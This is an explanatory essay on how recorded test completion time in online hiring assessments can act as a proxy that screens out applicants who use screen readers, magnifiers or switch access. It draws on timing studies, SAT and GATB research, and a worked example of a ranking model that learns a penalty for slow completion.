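# Disability and Proxy Variables in Algorithmic Hiring: The Case of Test Completion Time

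## How a hiring test can exclude disabled applicants without asking about disability

Many employers ask job applicants to take an online test and use the results to decide whom to interview. Employers often set a time limit, record how long each applicant takes, or count speed towards the score. Some disabled people need longer for reasons unrelated to the job. A selection system that counts time can therefore reject them even if it has no information about disability.

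In *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018), Shari Trewin, an accessibility researcher at IBM, imagines a job with 1,000 applicants, 50 of them disabled. Everyone takes an online test of their knowledge of the field, and an AI-based system uses the test results, résumés and application letters to suggest 20 people for interview. Five of the disabled applicants use assistive technology to operate a computer. They might use a screen reader, which turns the content of the screen into speech or braille and which people usually operate by keyboard, or a screen magnifier, which shows only an enlarged part of the screen at a time. The test is not fully accessible. For example, a chart might lack a text description, or a button might respond only to a mouse.

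The five applicants spend time getting the page to work as well as answering the questions. The test software logs the minutes and the answers but not the reason for a delay, so ten minutes lost to an unlabelled chart leave the same record as ten minutes of not knowing the answer. If the selection system treats a quick finish as a sign of skill, all five drop in the ranking. Even a small drop can exclude them, because only the top 2% of applicants get an interview. The recruiter then receives a list of 20 names that includes none of the five, even though no field in the data mentions disability and nobody has made a decision about disabled people.

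The outcome also looks unremarkable. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass a stage of selection, which here is 2% for the whole pool and zero for the five. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most successful group. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning. The ratio for the five is zero, but drawing 20 names at random from the 1,000 would also miss all five about nine times in ten. One shortlist without them is therefore very weak evidence that anything went wrong, even when something did.

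Two conditions have to hold for the example to work. The page must slow down people who use assistive technology, and time must count for something. Where an employer neither limits nor scores time, an awkward page is still a burden, but it does not cost anyone an interview by this route. (Trewin writes of "response times". Here completion time means the total an applicant takes over a test, and response time means the time for a single question.)

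### Online tests and their place in hiring

These tests are mostly aptitude tests. Imperial College London's *Mastering Online Assessments in Graduate Recruitment*, a guide for students, describes psychometric tests in general as timed and standardised, and lists numerical, verbal and abstract reasoning among the common types of aptitude test. In a numerical test, applicants typically make a calculation from a table or graph. In a verbal test, they read a short passage and work out what follows from it. They often also take situational judgement tests, in which they read about a situation at work and choose a response.

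Employers tend to place these tests between the application form and the first interview, when they have the most applicants to assess. In Britain, employers received 141 applications for each graduate role, according to the Institute of Student Employers' *Graduate jobs stabilise, but AI use disrupts recruitment* (2026). Few recruiters could interview that many applicants, but testing each additional one costs little when software marks the test.

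*Student Recruitment Survey 2025* (Lai and Hooley, 2025), produced for the same institute, gives a fair idea of how common automated testing is. It covers 155 employers that had received more than 1.8 million applications for about 31,000 student and graduate hires. Of the 124 employers that reported their selection methods, 40% used numerical reasoning tests, most often in the first round of assessment after the application form. Of the answers about how employers ran those tests, 57% were "fully automated".

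In that survey, "automated" systems use preset rules or benchmarks to carry out routine tasks or to decide by themselves whether to reject or progress a candidate. Lai and Hooley counted AI separately, as systems that learn from data. No employer reported a numerical test run wholly by AI, and the figure was 15% for game-based assessments, where such systems were most common. In Trewin's example, an AI system draws up the shortlist, but a time limit and a fixed pass mark would exclude applicants in much the same way. The exclusion does not depend on machine learning, though machine learning adds further ways for completion time to affect the result.

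These figures come from employers describing their own practice. Tyler, in *Graduate jobs and recruitment reality*, notes that the institute represents larger employers, so the 40% probably overstates the use of tests across the economy. *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* (2026), from the CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, similarly finds that adoption of many recruitment technologies "remains fairly limited", though the use of online tests is growing a little.

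In the survey of student employers, 29% of 109 respondents said they impose time limits on assessments to prevent or detect cheating. These employers may have no interest in how fast applicants work. They set the limit to stop applicants from looking up answers or asking a friend, but it also applies to screen-reader users, who may need more time.

### Power tests and speeded tests

Psychologists who study testing distinguish between power tests and speeded tests. A power test allows enough time for nearly everyone to attempt every question, so scores reflect what people can answer. In a speeded test, scores depend partly on how fast people work, even if no one meant to measure speed. A thirty-question test might be a power test if people have an hour to finish it, but would almost certainly be speeded if they had fifteen minutes.

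A test that nearly everyone finishes in time can still measure speed for people who use assistive technology. Suppose that 99% of applicants finish comfortably within the hour. By the usual definition this is a power test, and the employer can say in good faith that it does not measure speed. But if the remaining 1% includes most of the applicants who use screen readers, the test is speeded for them. They leave questions blank that they could have answered, and their scores depend on both their knowledge of the subject and how fast they can operate that particular page.

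Even if a test has no time limit, an employer can still use completion time to rank applicants. Applicants would find this much harder to notice than a countdown on the screen, and so harder to object to.

Some jobs, such as handling emergency calls, require speed. But a speed test is useful only to the extent that speed on the test resembles speed at work. A person who is slow on an unfamiliar, badly built test page may be quick with software they have set up and used for years.

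### Completion time as a proxy

The word "proxy" has two senses here, and completion time fits both. Trewin uses it to mean something people measure because they cannot measure what they care about. An employer wants to know how skilled applicants are, has a record of their completion times, and treats those times as a measure of skill. Trewin compares this to an example from the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, a tool that estimates the risk of child abuse for a county in Pennsylvania. The tool relies heavily on families' use of public assistance programmes, which poor families use more, so its estimates are biased against them.

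Research on fairness in machine learning usually uses the other sense, in which a proxy variable is a recorded quantity that carries information about an unrecorded characteristic. For example, a postcode can carry information about race, and completion time can carry information about whether an applicant uses assistive technology, and therefore about disability.

A variable can be very effective at excluding disabled people even when it is nearly useless for identifying them, which makes the problem easy to miss. Suppose that all five of the 1,000 applicants who use assistive technology take more than an hour to finish the test, along with 5% of the others. About 55 people then take more than an hour, and only one in eleven of them uses assistive technology, so nobody could work out from the log who is disabled. Yet a rule that rejects everyone over the hour removes all five users of assistive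 technology and only 5% of the other applicants.

Keeping disability out of the data therefore does not help much. Researchers call this policy "fairness through unawareness". The employer leaves out a protected characteristic (one on which the law forbids discrimination, such as sex, race or disability) and hopes its decisions will be fair. Trewin grants that this can work in some situations. It also matches existing practice, since many applicants prefer not to mention a disability and US law bars employers from asking about one before a job offer. It protects applicants from a recruiter who would reject them after learning of their disability. But it fails when the disability has already affected something else in the file, as it has with the five completion times. An employer with no information about disability will also struggle to detect this.

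Under US disability law, a selection criterion "screens out" disabled people if it excludes them or tends to exclude them. The phrase describes the criterion's effect on applicants, regardless of what the employer knew about them.

### How disability differs from sex and race

Much of the work on fair algorithms developed around sex and race, and some of its standard remedies work poorly for disability. Trewin illustrates this with face analysis. Researchers had found that prominent commercial systems made far more errors on black women than on white men. IBM rebalanced the training data for its own system and cut the disparity by an order of magnitude. This was possible because the developers knew which group they had too few pictures of and could collect more.

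Disabled people are too varied for developers to correct the data by adding more examples of one group. The US Census Bureau estimated that about one in five people in the United States has a disability, but these disabilities include blindness, partial sight, deafness, chronic pain, autism, paralysis and many others, in every degree and combination. Even people who share a label can have little in common. Two screen-magnifier users, for example, may work at quite different magnifications and lose time on different parts of a page. Machine learning finds patterns that recur across many examples, but a data set may include only two or three people with a given disability at a given severity, which is too few to form a pattern. Developers also often discard unusual records as noise. As a result, a model that does well on typical applicants may do badly on these people without anyone noticing.

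Disability can also change over time. A person's sight may worsen over a few years, and pain or fatigue may vary from week to week. An applicant who finished a test comfortably in March may not manage it in June, so for some people even an honest answer to a disability checkbox can soon be out of date.

Disability also depends on a person's surroundings. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities says it "results from the interaction between persons with impairments and attitudinal and environmental barriers". On this view, part of the five applicants' disadvantage comes from the test page, so it is not fixed. If the employer adds a text description to the chart, the same people with the same eyesight lose less time. Checkboxes on a form cannot record this, but the definition is hopeful because an employer can act on it.

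*Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) draws on a dispute in political philosophy about what a just society should distribute fairly. John Rawls's answer was resources, which for him included rights and opportunities as well as money. Amartya Sen and others replied that people differ in what they can do with the same resources, and that a measure that ignores this is biased against disabled people. Lundgard argues that this objection also applies to machine learning. It applies directly to timed tests, because giving every applicant the same forty minutes does not give them all an equal chance to show what they know.

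Employers often do not know who is disabled, because applicants have good reason not to disclose a disability. For *The Disability Employment Puzzle*, Ameri, Schur and colleagues (2015) sent applications from fictional, well-qualified candidates to 6,016 advertised accounting jobs in the United States in the summer of 2013. A third of the cover letters disclosed a spinal cord injury, a third disclosed Asperger's syndrome, and a third mentioned no disability. The researchers picked these two conditions because neither should make anyone a worse accountant. Employers showed interest in 6.58% of the candidates who mentioned no disability and in 4.87% of those who disclosed one, which is 26% fewer positive responses. The gap was wider, at 34%, among candidates with an accounting certificate and six years in the profession.

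The 26% gap counts any sign of interest, including a request for more documents. The gap for interview invitations alone was 11%, too small in this sample to rule out chance. But Ameri and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound because some employers surely never read the cover letter. Neither condition involves sight, but they also describe a 2014 Belgian experiment in which employers responded 47% less often to candidates who were blind, deaf or autistic.

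This evidence shows that staying silent about a disability can be sensible, but not how many applicants do so. Ameri and colleagues assume that most would not reveal a disability in an application. A disabled applicant can ask for an accommodation (a "reasonable adjustment" in British law), which is a change to the test or its conditions, such as extra time. But asking usually means disclosing a disability, or at least hinting at one, to the employer or test company before anybody has read the application. Applicants who would rather not do that take the test under the standard time limit, which puts them at a disadvantage if they need more time.

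## Why screen-reader and magnifier users can take longer

Applicants who use assistive technology often have more to do within the standard time limit than other applicants. Completion time covers at least six activities: finding one's place on the page, reading, thinking, entering the answer, checking it, and recovering from faults in the page. Employers give aptitude tests to assess the thinking and, in a verbal test, the reading, but the recorded completion time is only the total for all these activities.

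People take longer on different activities depending on how they use the computer. The table shows the usual pattern, though many people combine methods, such as using a magnifier for charts and a screen reader for long passages.

| Activity | Screen-reader user | Magnifier user | Person with limited hand movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one's place | Longer: moves through the page item by item | Longer: moves a small window around the page | Looking takes no longer, but scrolling may |
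| Reading | Depends on the speed of the speech or braille | Longer: few words fit on the screen | Little change |
| Thinking | More to hold in memory | More to hold in memory | Little change |
| Entering the answer | Longer: hears the choices in turn | Longer: has to bring the choices into view | Often much longer |
| Checking | Longer: listens again | Longer: moves back to look | Quick, unless something needs correcting |
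| Recovering from faults | Longer: has to work out by ear what went wrong | Longer: may miss a message outside the window | Longer: has to repeat slow movements |

### Moving around the page

A sighted person finds the question, the chart and the answers by glancing around the page. A screen reader turns the same page into a single list of headings, text, buttons and menus, as *Adapting Online Customer Reviews for Blind Users* (2025) explains, and the user moves through the list by keyboard. Experienced users skip parts of the list by jumping between headings, searching for a word or using shortcuts, but they can jump only if the page has headings or other points to jump to.

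For *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing the same 60 everyday tasks on a Windows laptop, such as putting a frying pan in an online shopping basket or making a chart in Excel. The sighted group averaged 92 seconds a task, and the blind and low-vision group averaged 211 seconds, or 2.28 times as long.

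The two groups worked at almost the same pace, at 0.79 and 0.85 actions per second, but the blind and low-vision group needed far more actions. They made about 179 key presses per task, compared with 73 key presses and mouse actions for the sighted group. Of their key presses, 72% were of the Tab or arrow keys, which mostly move the user around the screen. They also checked more, waiting for the screen reader's speech to finish before going on and often repeating an action to confirm that it had worked. This prevented mistakes but slowed them down, which would put them at a disadvantage on a timed test.

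These were not test questions, and the conditions differed slightly between the groups. All the blind and low-vision participants operated the laptop remotely, while five of the eight sighted participants sat in front of it. The researchers checked beforehand that the remote connection caused no meaningful delay.

Magnifying text leaves room for fewer characters on each line and fewer lines on the screen. *Reconciling print size and display size constraints on reading* (Atilgan, Xiong and Legge, 2020) shows that this can limit reading speed. In *Reading with Screen Magnification* (Heo, Manduchi and Chung, 2024), which analysed the eye movements of 18 low-vision readers, the readers chose an average magnification of 5.4 times. At that setting, a full-screen magnifier shows about 3% of the normal view at once, so the reader has to slide the view along each line and then move back to find the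 start of the next. Moving back took 18% of reading time in an earlier study, *Screen Magnification for Readers with Low Vision* (Tang, Manduchi and colleagues, 2023).

*Quantifying the Cost of Manual Navigation* (Gallardo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the time spent on a task such movement can take up. Five people with low vision read aloud all the headlines on newspaper pages of 8 to 11 articles. They took 115 seconds a page on a tablet where they had to zoom and drag with their fingers, and 66 seconds on a version rearranged in large print. The average time to move between headlines fell from 8.0 to 3.5 seconds, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. All five were over 65 and used touch gestures rather than the magnification software an applicant might have on a laptop, so the exact figures may not carry over.

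Even the mouse pointer can be hard to find. In *Sunny Pointer* (2020), six people who had lost peripheral vision took an average of 17 seconds to locate it on the screen, but only 2.5 seconds with a pointer designed to be easier to find.

A person with limited hand movement may read the page as fast as anyone but take longer to select an answer. Some people use a keyboard because they cannot steer a mouse. Others use a switch, such as a single large button. Software highlights the controls on the screen one after another, and the user presses the switch when the highlight reaches the right one. If the highlight moves once a second and the answer is the eighth control, choosing it takes about eight seconds. A user who misses it has to wait for the highlight to come round again.

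Timing studies of this group are scarcer, but Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues ran a suggestive experiment with an AI agent that operates a computer from screenshots. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, averaged 325 seconds per task across their 60 tasks with a mouse and keyboard, and 651 seconds with the keyboard alone. They meant the keyboard-only condition to approximate screen-reader use, but the agent still received images of the whole screen, so it was closer to a sighted person who cannot use a mouse. With the mouse restored and the view magnified to 150%, it averaged 1,072 seconds.

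The agent had the same abilities throughout, so the interface must explain the change. The size of the change is less trustworthy, because some of the extra time was spent on longer failed attempts. The researchers allowed the agent 100 steps in the restricted conditions and 50 in the normal one, and it completed only 42% of tasks by keyboard and 28% with magnification, compared with 78% normally.

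### One question, coded well and badly

Suppose a numerical test includes a bar chart of sales in four regions over two years, and test takers must choose from four answers to say which region's sales grew by the largest percentage.

On a well-coded page, the question number is a heading, and the chart comes with a table of its eight figures. *ChartA11y* (2024) notes that accessibility guidelines often advise a text or table alternative. The answers are standard radio buttons, which let the user select one option, and every control has a label that a screen reader can announce.

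A screen-reader user can take longer on this question even when nothing goes wrong. The user presses a key to jump to the heading and listens to the question. If it is 60 words long and the speech runs at 300 words a minute, this takes 12 seconds, about as long as reading it by eye. The user then steps through the table, and the software announces the region and year with each figure. A sighted applicant might rule out two regions at a glance because their bars hardly change, but the screen-reader user hears all eight figures and probably goes back to some of them while working out the percentages. The user then listens to the four answers, selects one, listens to confirm that the right one is selected, and moves to the button for the next question.

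A magnifier user may see two of the bars but not the key that explains their colours, or the scale at the side. In *Improving Low-Vision Chart Accessibility via On-Cursor Visual Context* (2026), low-vision participants had to pan around charts to track and compare values, and one said that a computer's magnifier "can make it very tedious to navigate". The table helps magnifier users too, because its figures sit close together. Someone who uses a keyboard because of limited hand movement loses little time on this page, because they press Tab to reach the answers and an arrow key to choose one.

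Now suppose a developer has coded the page badly, although it looks the same. The chart is a picture with no description, so the screen reader announces "image" or reads a file name. The question number is ordinary text in a large font, not a heading, so the user can't jump to it and has to get past the logo, the menu and the countdown every time a new question loads. The answers are coloured boxes that respond only to a mouse. The screen reader reads their text but does not announce that they are choices or which one is selected, and the Tab key skips them.

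When a question's figures appear only in a picture, a screen-reader user may go back to look for a table, restart the screen reader, or try a command that imitates a mouse click. Extra time would not make the figures readable, but the user spends time finding that out and has less left for the next question.

A message such as "Please select an answer" may appear at the top of the page, outside the magnifier user's window, so the button for the next question seems broken. The keyboard user cannot reach the boxes with the keys and has to move a pointer onto them by some slower method. A sighted person using a mouse would not notice any difference between the two versions.

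McDonnall, Boydstun and Steverson (*Is One Enough?*, 2025) surveyed 274 employed Americans who were blind or legally blind and used a screen reader at work. Of those, 62% used more than one screen reader. When asked how they chose between them, more than half of this group said they tried another when the first one did not work. Switching is a sensible response to a broken page, but it takes time during a timed test.

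Unfamiliar software makes recovery harder. In *From Struggle to Success* (2026), screen-reader users attempted computer tasks that were new to them. They completed an average of 0.5 out of two tasks with their usual sources of help, including search engines and AI assistants, and 1.5 with a tool that guided them through the steps. A hiring test is also unfamiliar to most applicants, and the rules may forbid outside help.

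### How much longer people take

The best-known comparison is in *The Web* (2004), from the Disability Rights Commission, then Britain's public body for disability rights. Researchers at City University in London compared blind people with a matched group of non-disabled people on six websites, three with high accessibility ratings and three with low ones. The commission also expressed the times on a scale where 100 is the non-disabled group's time on the more accessible sites.

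| | Accessible sites | Inaccessible sites |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disabled group | 36 seconds (100) | 52 seconds (146) |
| Blind group | 114 seconds (321) | 173 seconds (486) |

Blind people took more than three times as long as non-disabled people even on the accessible sites, so good coding did not remove the gap. Bad coding increased both groups' task times by about half. The absolute increase matters more on a timed test, and it was 59 seconds a task for the blind group and 16 for the non-disabled group. The blind group also completed only 67% of its tasks on the inaccessible sites, while the non-disabled group completed all of them.

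The report does not say how many people took part, and websites and screen readers have changed a great deal since 2004. Still, the ratio was fairly similar, at 2.28, in the 2026 recordings by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues, who had checked that every task was possible by keyboard. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) cites earlier research in which blind people spent 106 seconds going through search results and sighted people spent 36, a ratio of about three. *Adapting Online Customer Reviews for Blind Users* refers to studies in which screen-reader users were "typically an order of magnitude slower", but none of the ratios above comes close to that.

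The commission gives no times for people with limited hand movement, but it does report how a panel of 50 disabled people performed on tasks across 100 websites. Physically impaired members, whose difficulties included tremor and poor control of their arms or hands, succeeded in 85% of their tasks and rated them 6.8 out of 7 for ease. Blind members succeeded in 53% and gave a rating of 4.2. A high success rate does not rule out slow work, and the panel had no time limit.

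The difference on a test may be less than the threefold difference on websites, because a test involves more thinking. A sighted applicant might spend 90 seconds on a question, half of it thinking. A screen-reader user who thinks just as fast but needs three times as long for everything else would take 180 seconds, or twice as long. The ratio would be higher for a test of quick, easy questions and lower for one with a few hard problems.

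Studies of the SAT, the American college admission test, found differences of roughly this size. Ragosta and Wendler (1992), in *Eligibility Issues and Comparable Time Limits for Disabled and Nondisabled SAT Examinees*, used timing records, past results and a questionnaire to work out what limits would let about the same percentage of disabled and non-disabled students finish each section. For most disabled students the answer was between 1.5 and 2 times the standard time. For blind students who used a braille or cassette version, it was between two and three times. (The College Board's *Taking the SAT with Accommodations* still lists time and a half and double time among its options.)

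These students worked from paper, braille or tape, so the study cannot show how using a web page affects the time taken. It also concerns education rather than hiring. Daley, Dollard and colleagues used the SAT data in a monograph on testing disabled job applicants because there was so little research on disabled people competing for jobs.

Packer (1987), in *SAT Testing Time for Students With Disabilities*, reports average times for disabled students tested between 1979 and 1983. Students with physical or learning disabilities took 4.3 to 4.7 hours. The abstract gives 6.0 hours for braille and 5.4 for cassette, but attributes both to "hearing impaired students". This is probably a mistake for visually impaired students, since people who cannot hear well are unlikely to choose a recording.

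Packer also compared time with scores, and the results give little support for treating speed as a sign of skill. In the mathematics sections, students who took longer tended to score higher in every disability group. In the verbal sections, longer times went with lower scores among physically disabled and visually impaired students, but with higher scores among students with hearing impairments or learning disabilities.

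Slower groups also did not necessarily do worse. Bennett, Rock and Kaplan (1985) found in *The Psychometric Characteristics of the SAT for Nine Handicapped Groups* that visually impaired and physically disabled students who took the SAT under special conditions scored about as well as other students. College applicants are a select group, but applicants for graduate jobs are too.

The commission estimated the effect of faulty pages by comparing accessible sites with inaccessible ones. In *Lost Time and Frustration*, from the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), blind and low-vision participants described individual tasks in which they had met a digital barrier, and reported spending 55% of the total time dealing with the barrier. One woman could not enter her cities and dates on an airline's website, tried again on her phone, and then spent three hours on a call, two of them on hold.

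The 55% is self-reported and applies to tasks where something went wrong. AFB infers from it that a task that takes a sighted person 45 minutes would take a blind or low-vision person 100. This assumes that the two would be equally fast without barriers, which the times on the commission's accessible sites contradict. The figure is better evidence of how much time a faulty page can waste than of how blind and sighted people's completion times compare.

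### The person and the page together

Screen-reader users can take longer on a test even if they take in information quickly. *Expanding a Large Inclusive Study of Human Listening Rates* (Bragg, Reinecke and Ladner, 2021) reports that people normally speak at 120 to 180 words a minute, while some experienced screen-reader users set their software to as many as 500. In the paper's online study, 1,409 volunteers listened to synthetic speech at various speeds and answered questions about what they had heard. The study adjusted the speed according to their answers to find the fastest rate each person could understand.

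The averages were almost identical, at 301 words a minute for visually impaired people and 297 for sighted people. But fewer than half of the 268 visually impaired participants used a screen reader, and age made a large difference. Visually impaired people under 45 typically had the highest rates in the study, and those over 45 the lowest. Each additional year of screen-reader use was associated with a higher rate among visually impaired participants, especially younger ones. The advantage therefore seems to go to people who started young and have practiced a lot, as many blind graduates applying for their first job have.

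The researchers added headings, labels and text alternatives to the page and tested it with several screen readers, but visually impaired participants still tended to take longer to answer the questions. They think this was because participants had to have all the answer choices and controls read aloud. Even someone who can understand speech at twice the normal rate may be slow to get through a multiple-choice question.

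Blind people are not always slower with charts either. In *They Aren't Built For Me* (2024), blind and visually impaired people read raised-line charts by touch and took an average of 27 seconds for each judgement. Sighted people in an earlier online study averaged 54 seconds. The researchers had expected the touch readers to be slower. The two averages are not directly comparable, because people working online at home may stop to do something else, but the 27-second average shows that blind people do not need minutes to read a chart in a suitable form.

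Comparisons of the same people under different conditions are more convincing, because ability stays constant. *Spatial Organization Is Accessibility Structure* (November 2026) tested a screen reader for phones that lets users move through a screen by its sections instead of item by item. Ten people used both this screen reader and TalkBack, the usual one on Android phones. With the new one, their average time per task fell from 58 to 38 seconds, and the number of items they visited fell from 17.9 to 9.7. They completed about as many tasks either way. Two of the ten were no faster, and the new method did not suit every kind of task.

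Larger type can also help people with poor sight read faster. *The Impact of Electronic Reading Devices on Reading Speed and Comfort* reports that the 11 people with the poorest sight in its sample read 101 words a minute on an iPad in 12-point type and 135 in 18-point. The 60 people with good sight read slightly slower in the larger type, at 221 words a minute instead of 230. The larger type therefore narrowed the gap between the groups from 129 words a minute to 86.

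At work, people can often choose their software and learn its shortcuts. In the survey by McDonnall and colleagues, 53% of those who used one screen reader and 39% of those who used several said that working as efficiently as sighted colleagues was a challenge. Across both groups, more than half did not report this challenge. The answers are self-assessments, and the survey included only people with jobs, so it leaves out anyone a timed test had kept out of work.

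## How completion time lowers a score and enters a trained model

Taking longer on a test can keep an applicant from getting an interview in four ways. A time limit can end the test before the applicant reaches every question. The website can close a slow applicant's session and record a withdrawal. A scoring rule can award more points for quick answers. An employer can also feed the recorded time into a model that ranks applicants. Time limits are the best documented, because test publishers tell applicants about them in advance.

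### Time limits and unreached questions

The Criteria Cognitive Aptitude Test gives applicants 15 minutes for 50 questions, or 18 seconds each. The publisher's page for employers, Criteria Corp's *Criteria Cognitive Aptitude Test (CCAT)*, reports that people have taken the test more than 10 million times. The company's guide for applicants, *What to Expect on the Criteria Cognitive Aptitude Test (CCAT)*, reports that fewer than 1% of applicants answer all 50 questions and that the average applicant gets 24 right. Employers receive the number of right answers and a percentile. Another publisher, Wonderlic, allows 12 minutes for 50 questions.

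Other tests are less hurried but still leave little spare time. SHL's *Verify G+ Test* has at most 30 questions and a 36-minute limit, and SHL reports an average testing time of 32 to 36 minutes. If the typical applicant uses nearly all the time allowed, someone who needs 50% more time will probably not finish.

Employment tests already had time limits this tight in the 1980s. The US Employment Service assessed job seekers with the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), and a review committee examined more than 15,000 of their answer sheets, most from 1988. The National Academies' *Problematic Features of the GATB* reports that fewer than 1% of these job seekers finished each subtest. By the usual standard, at least 90% of people should have time to finish a power test. To meet that standard for white applicants in Michigan, the 25-question arithmetic reasoning subtest would have had to end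 at the ninth question. The committee accepted that speed belonged in a subtest on matching pictures of tools, but thought that an untimed test might measure arithmetic reasoning more accurately.

The GATB also had a problem with slow answer entry. Applicants had to fill in large bubbles on a machine-readable sheet, which took so long that the 1970 manual included a table for adjusting scores upwards. The test's developers had therefore accepted that slow entry lowers scores for reasons unrelated to ability. An applicant who selects answers with a switch or a screen reader has the same problem, probably to a greater degree.

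Suppose a test has 40 questions, a limit of 30 minutes and a pass mark of 24. Two applicants each correctly answer 80% of the questions they reach. One takes 40 seconds per question, reaches all 40 with three minutes to spare, and scores 32 on average. The other uses a screen reader and takes 80 seconds per question, so reaches only 22 and scores 17.6 on average.

The screen-reader user could not have passed by knowing more, because even answering all 22 attempted questions correctly would have left the score below 24. At the same pace and accuracy, this applicant would need 40 minutes to reach the average score of 24 and just over 53 minutes to attempt every question.

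Guessing helps fast applicants more than slow ones. Criteria Corp tells applicants that wrong answers carry no penalty and advises them to guess when they get stuck. If each question in the example has four choices, random guesses on the 18 unreached questions would add 4.5 marks on average and give the screen-reader user about a three in ten chance of passing. But only 40 seconds remain after question 22, which might be just enough for someone with a mouse to mark 18 answers but almost certainly not for someone who has to listen for the controls.

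In an extreme case, one GATB subtest gave applicants six minutes to decide whether the names in each of 150 pairs were the same or different. The National Academies committee calculated that anyone who gave the same answer for every pair, without reading the names, could expect about 75 right answers, a score above the 98th percentile.

A time limit can also lower the scores of people who reach every question. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (Gonthier, 2023) compared three degrees of time pressure on Raven's matrices, a reasoning test of completing patterns. Even when the limit left everyone enough time to work at a leisurely pace, people sped up from the first question, and by more than they needed to. Time pressure lowered accuracy by 0.35 standard deviations, even after Gonthier controlled for the time people spent on each question. The experiment did not involve assistive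 technology, but an applicant who discovers that the page is slow has more reason than most to hurry.

Not every test with a time limit counts as speeded by the usual measures. In *Determining the Appropriateness of Extended Time Accommodations in Standardized Cognitive Ability Testing*, Furlano, Goodrich and colleagues (2021) examined the results of 12,555 applicants to the Canadian military on a 60-question aptitude test. For each question, they calculated what share of the applicants who had not answered it correctly had never reached it. The share was never above 23%, below the 30% they used as the sign of a speeded question.

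Yet in two further experiments, with 122 military trainees and 234 people at a university, participants with and without learning disabilities scored higher when they had extra time. The time limit had lowered scores on a test that the first analysis had classed as unspeeded. An average over 12,555 people would also barely change if five of them used screen readers and all five ran out of time.

### Timeouts recorded as withdrawals

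Websites often close a session after a period of inactivity, usually for security. An applicant using a screen reader may send nothing to the server for several minutes while listening to a long passage or trying to work out why a button does nothing. If the session closes, the recruitment system may mark the application as incomplete or withdrawn, as it would for someone who had lost interest. The same can happen when an applicant gives up on a page that does not work with a screen reader. This mechanism is plausible but not documented.

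Being counted as withdrawn would in one respect harm an applicant more than a low score, because the applicant may have no result at all, whereas someone who runs out of time has at least some right answers on file. The employer's statistics can also look better than they should. If ten users of assistive technology start a test, the system logs six as withdrawn, and two of the other four pass, the pass rate is 50% among those who finished but 20% among those who started.

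### Scoring rules that reward speed

Some tests count speed directly. Gonthier mentions the Wechsler intelligence tests, some parts of which give bonus points for quick answers. *A Solution to the Measurement Problem in the Idiographic Approach* describes a more explicit rule, used in a practice system for children. Each question has a time limit, and each second left adds one point for a right answer or subtracts one for a wrong answer. With a limit of 20 seconds, a right answer after 8 seconds earns 12 points and a wrong one after 5 seconds loses 15.

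The designers wanted the rule to be fair. Some children work cautiously and others rush, and a system that looked only at speed on easy questions would underestimate the cautious ones. The rule makes the trade-off between speed and accuracy explicit and discourages fast guessing. But it assumes that people can choose how to balance the two, and a screen-reader user who has to wait for the software to read out four answers has much less choice.

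Under this rule, with a limit of 90 seconds a question, the two applicants from the earlier example would get very different scores even though they know equally much. Each gets 80% right and 20% wrong, so each earns on average 0.6 points for every second left. The one who takes 40 seconds averages 30 points a question, five times the average of 6 for the one who takes 80 seconds.

These examples come from intelligence testing and education. In hiring, Criteria Corp says it counts right answers, and Wonderlic says it also accounts for each question's difficulty and the effect of guessing. Neither company's published scoring description includes a bonus for speed. An employer could still add one after scoring, for instance by using completion time to break ties between applicants.

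### Completion time as an input to a model

Test software usually records completion time, so a developer building a model to rank applicants may include it without much thought. The developer may also have some reason to expect it to be useful. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, from September 2026, describes a workplace assessment that turns response times into an index of "processing efficiency". Participants who were more accurate also tended to score higher on the index, with a correlation of 0.249, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The most efficient quarter got 54% of answers right, and the rest got 45%. This correlation is weak, but many algorithms will use it if it improves their predictions at all.

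Even a small weight on time can have a large effect on someone whose time is unusual. Suppose a model calculates an applicant's score in this way:

score = accuracy − 0.3 × completion time

The model measures accuracy and time in standard deviations from the average. Completion time averages 25 minutes, with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, and is unrelated to accuracy. If both follow a bell curve, an applicant who is 2.3 standard deviations above average in accuracy would rank about 11th of 1,000 on accuracy alone. The table shows how the same applicant would rank under this model.

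| Completion time | Approximate rank among 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 14th |
| 30 minutes | 33rd |
| 35 minutes | 69th |
| 40 minutes | 130th |
| 45 minutes | 222nd |

If the employer interviews 20 people, as in Trewin's example, this applicant can take only about two minutes longer than typical and still be interviewed. Someone who took 45 minutes would need accuracy that about one applicant in 7,500 reaches. A time of 45 minutes is plausible because it is 1.8 times the typical time, within the range of 1.5 to 2 times that Ragosta and Wendler estimated most disabled students would need on the SAT.

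A routine check of which inputs matter most might not reveal any of this. Completion time accounts for only about 8% of the variation in scores across the whole pool, because most people finish within a few minutes of each other. A developer would therefore find that accuracy matters far more than time.

### How training produces the weight

A trained model can give slower applicants lower scores without anyone deciding that it should. To train the model, a developer might use records of several hundred past hires, including their test accuracy, completion time and later performance ratings. Training adjusts the model's weights until its predictions match the ratings as closely as possible. If people who finished sooner tended to get slightly better ratings, completion time receives a negative weight.

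The pattern may be real for those employees. Nearly all of them used a mouse and an ordinary screen, so the differences in their times came mostly from reading and thinking. The weight is a problem when the model applies it to an applicant who spent an extra 20 minutes finding the answer buttons.

A few counterexamples in the data reduce the penalty for slow completion only slightly. Suppose that 3 of 500 past hires used assistive technology, took 45 minutes, and performed as well as colleagues with the same accuracy. Extreme values like these affect an ordinary linear regression unusually strongly, but these three would still reduce the weight on time only from 0.3 to about 0.26. The model would still deduct about 1.3 points from anyone who took 45 minutes, including those three, despite their equal performance. If the developer had discarded the three as errors, the weight would have stayed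 at 0.3.

Part of the problem is that a linear model extends the pattern far beyond the completion times it was learned from. Almost no ordinary applicants in the example take as long as 45 minutes, so the data contain hardly any evidence about how someone who takes that long would perform. A decision tree, which groups people by cut-off points, would not increase the penalty indefinitely, but it would put the 45-minute applicant in the same group as the slowest ordinary hires and predict the same performance for both.

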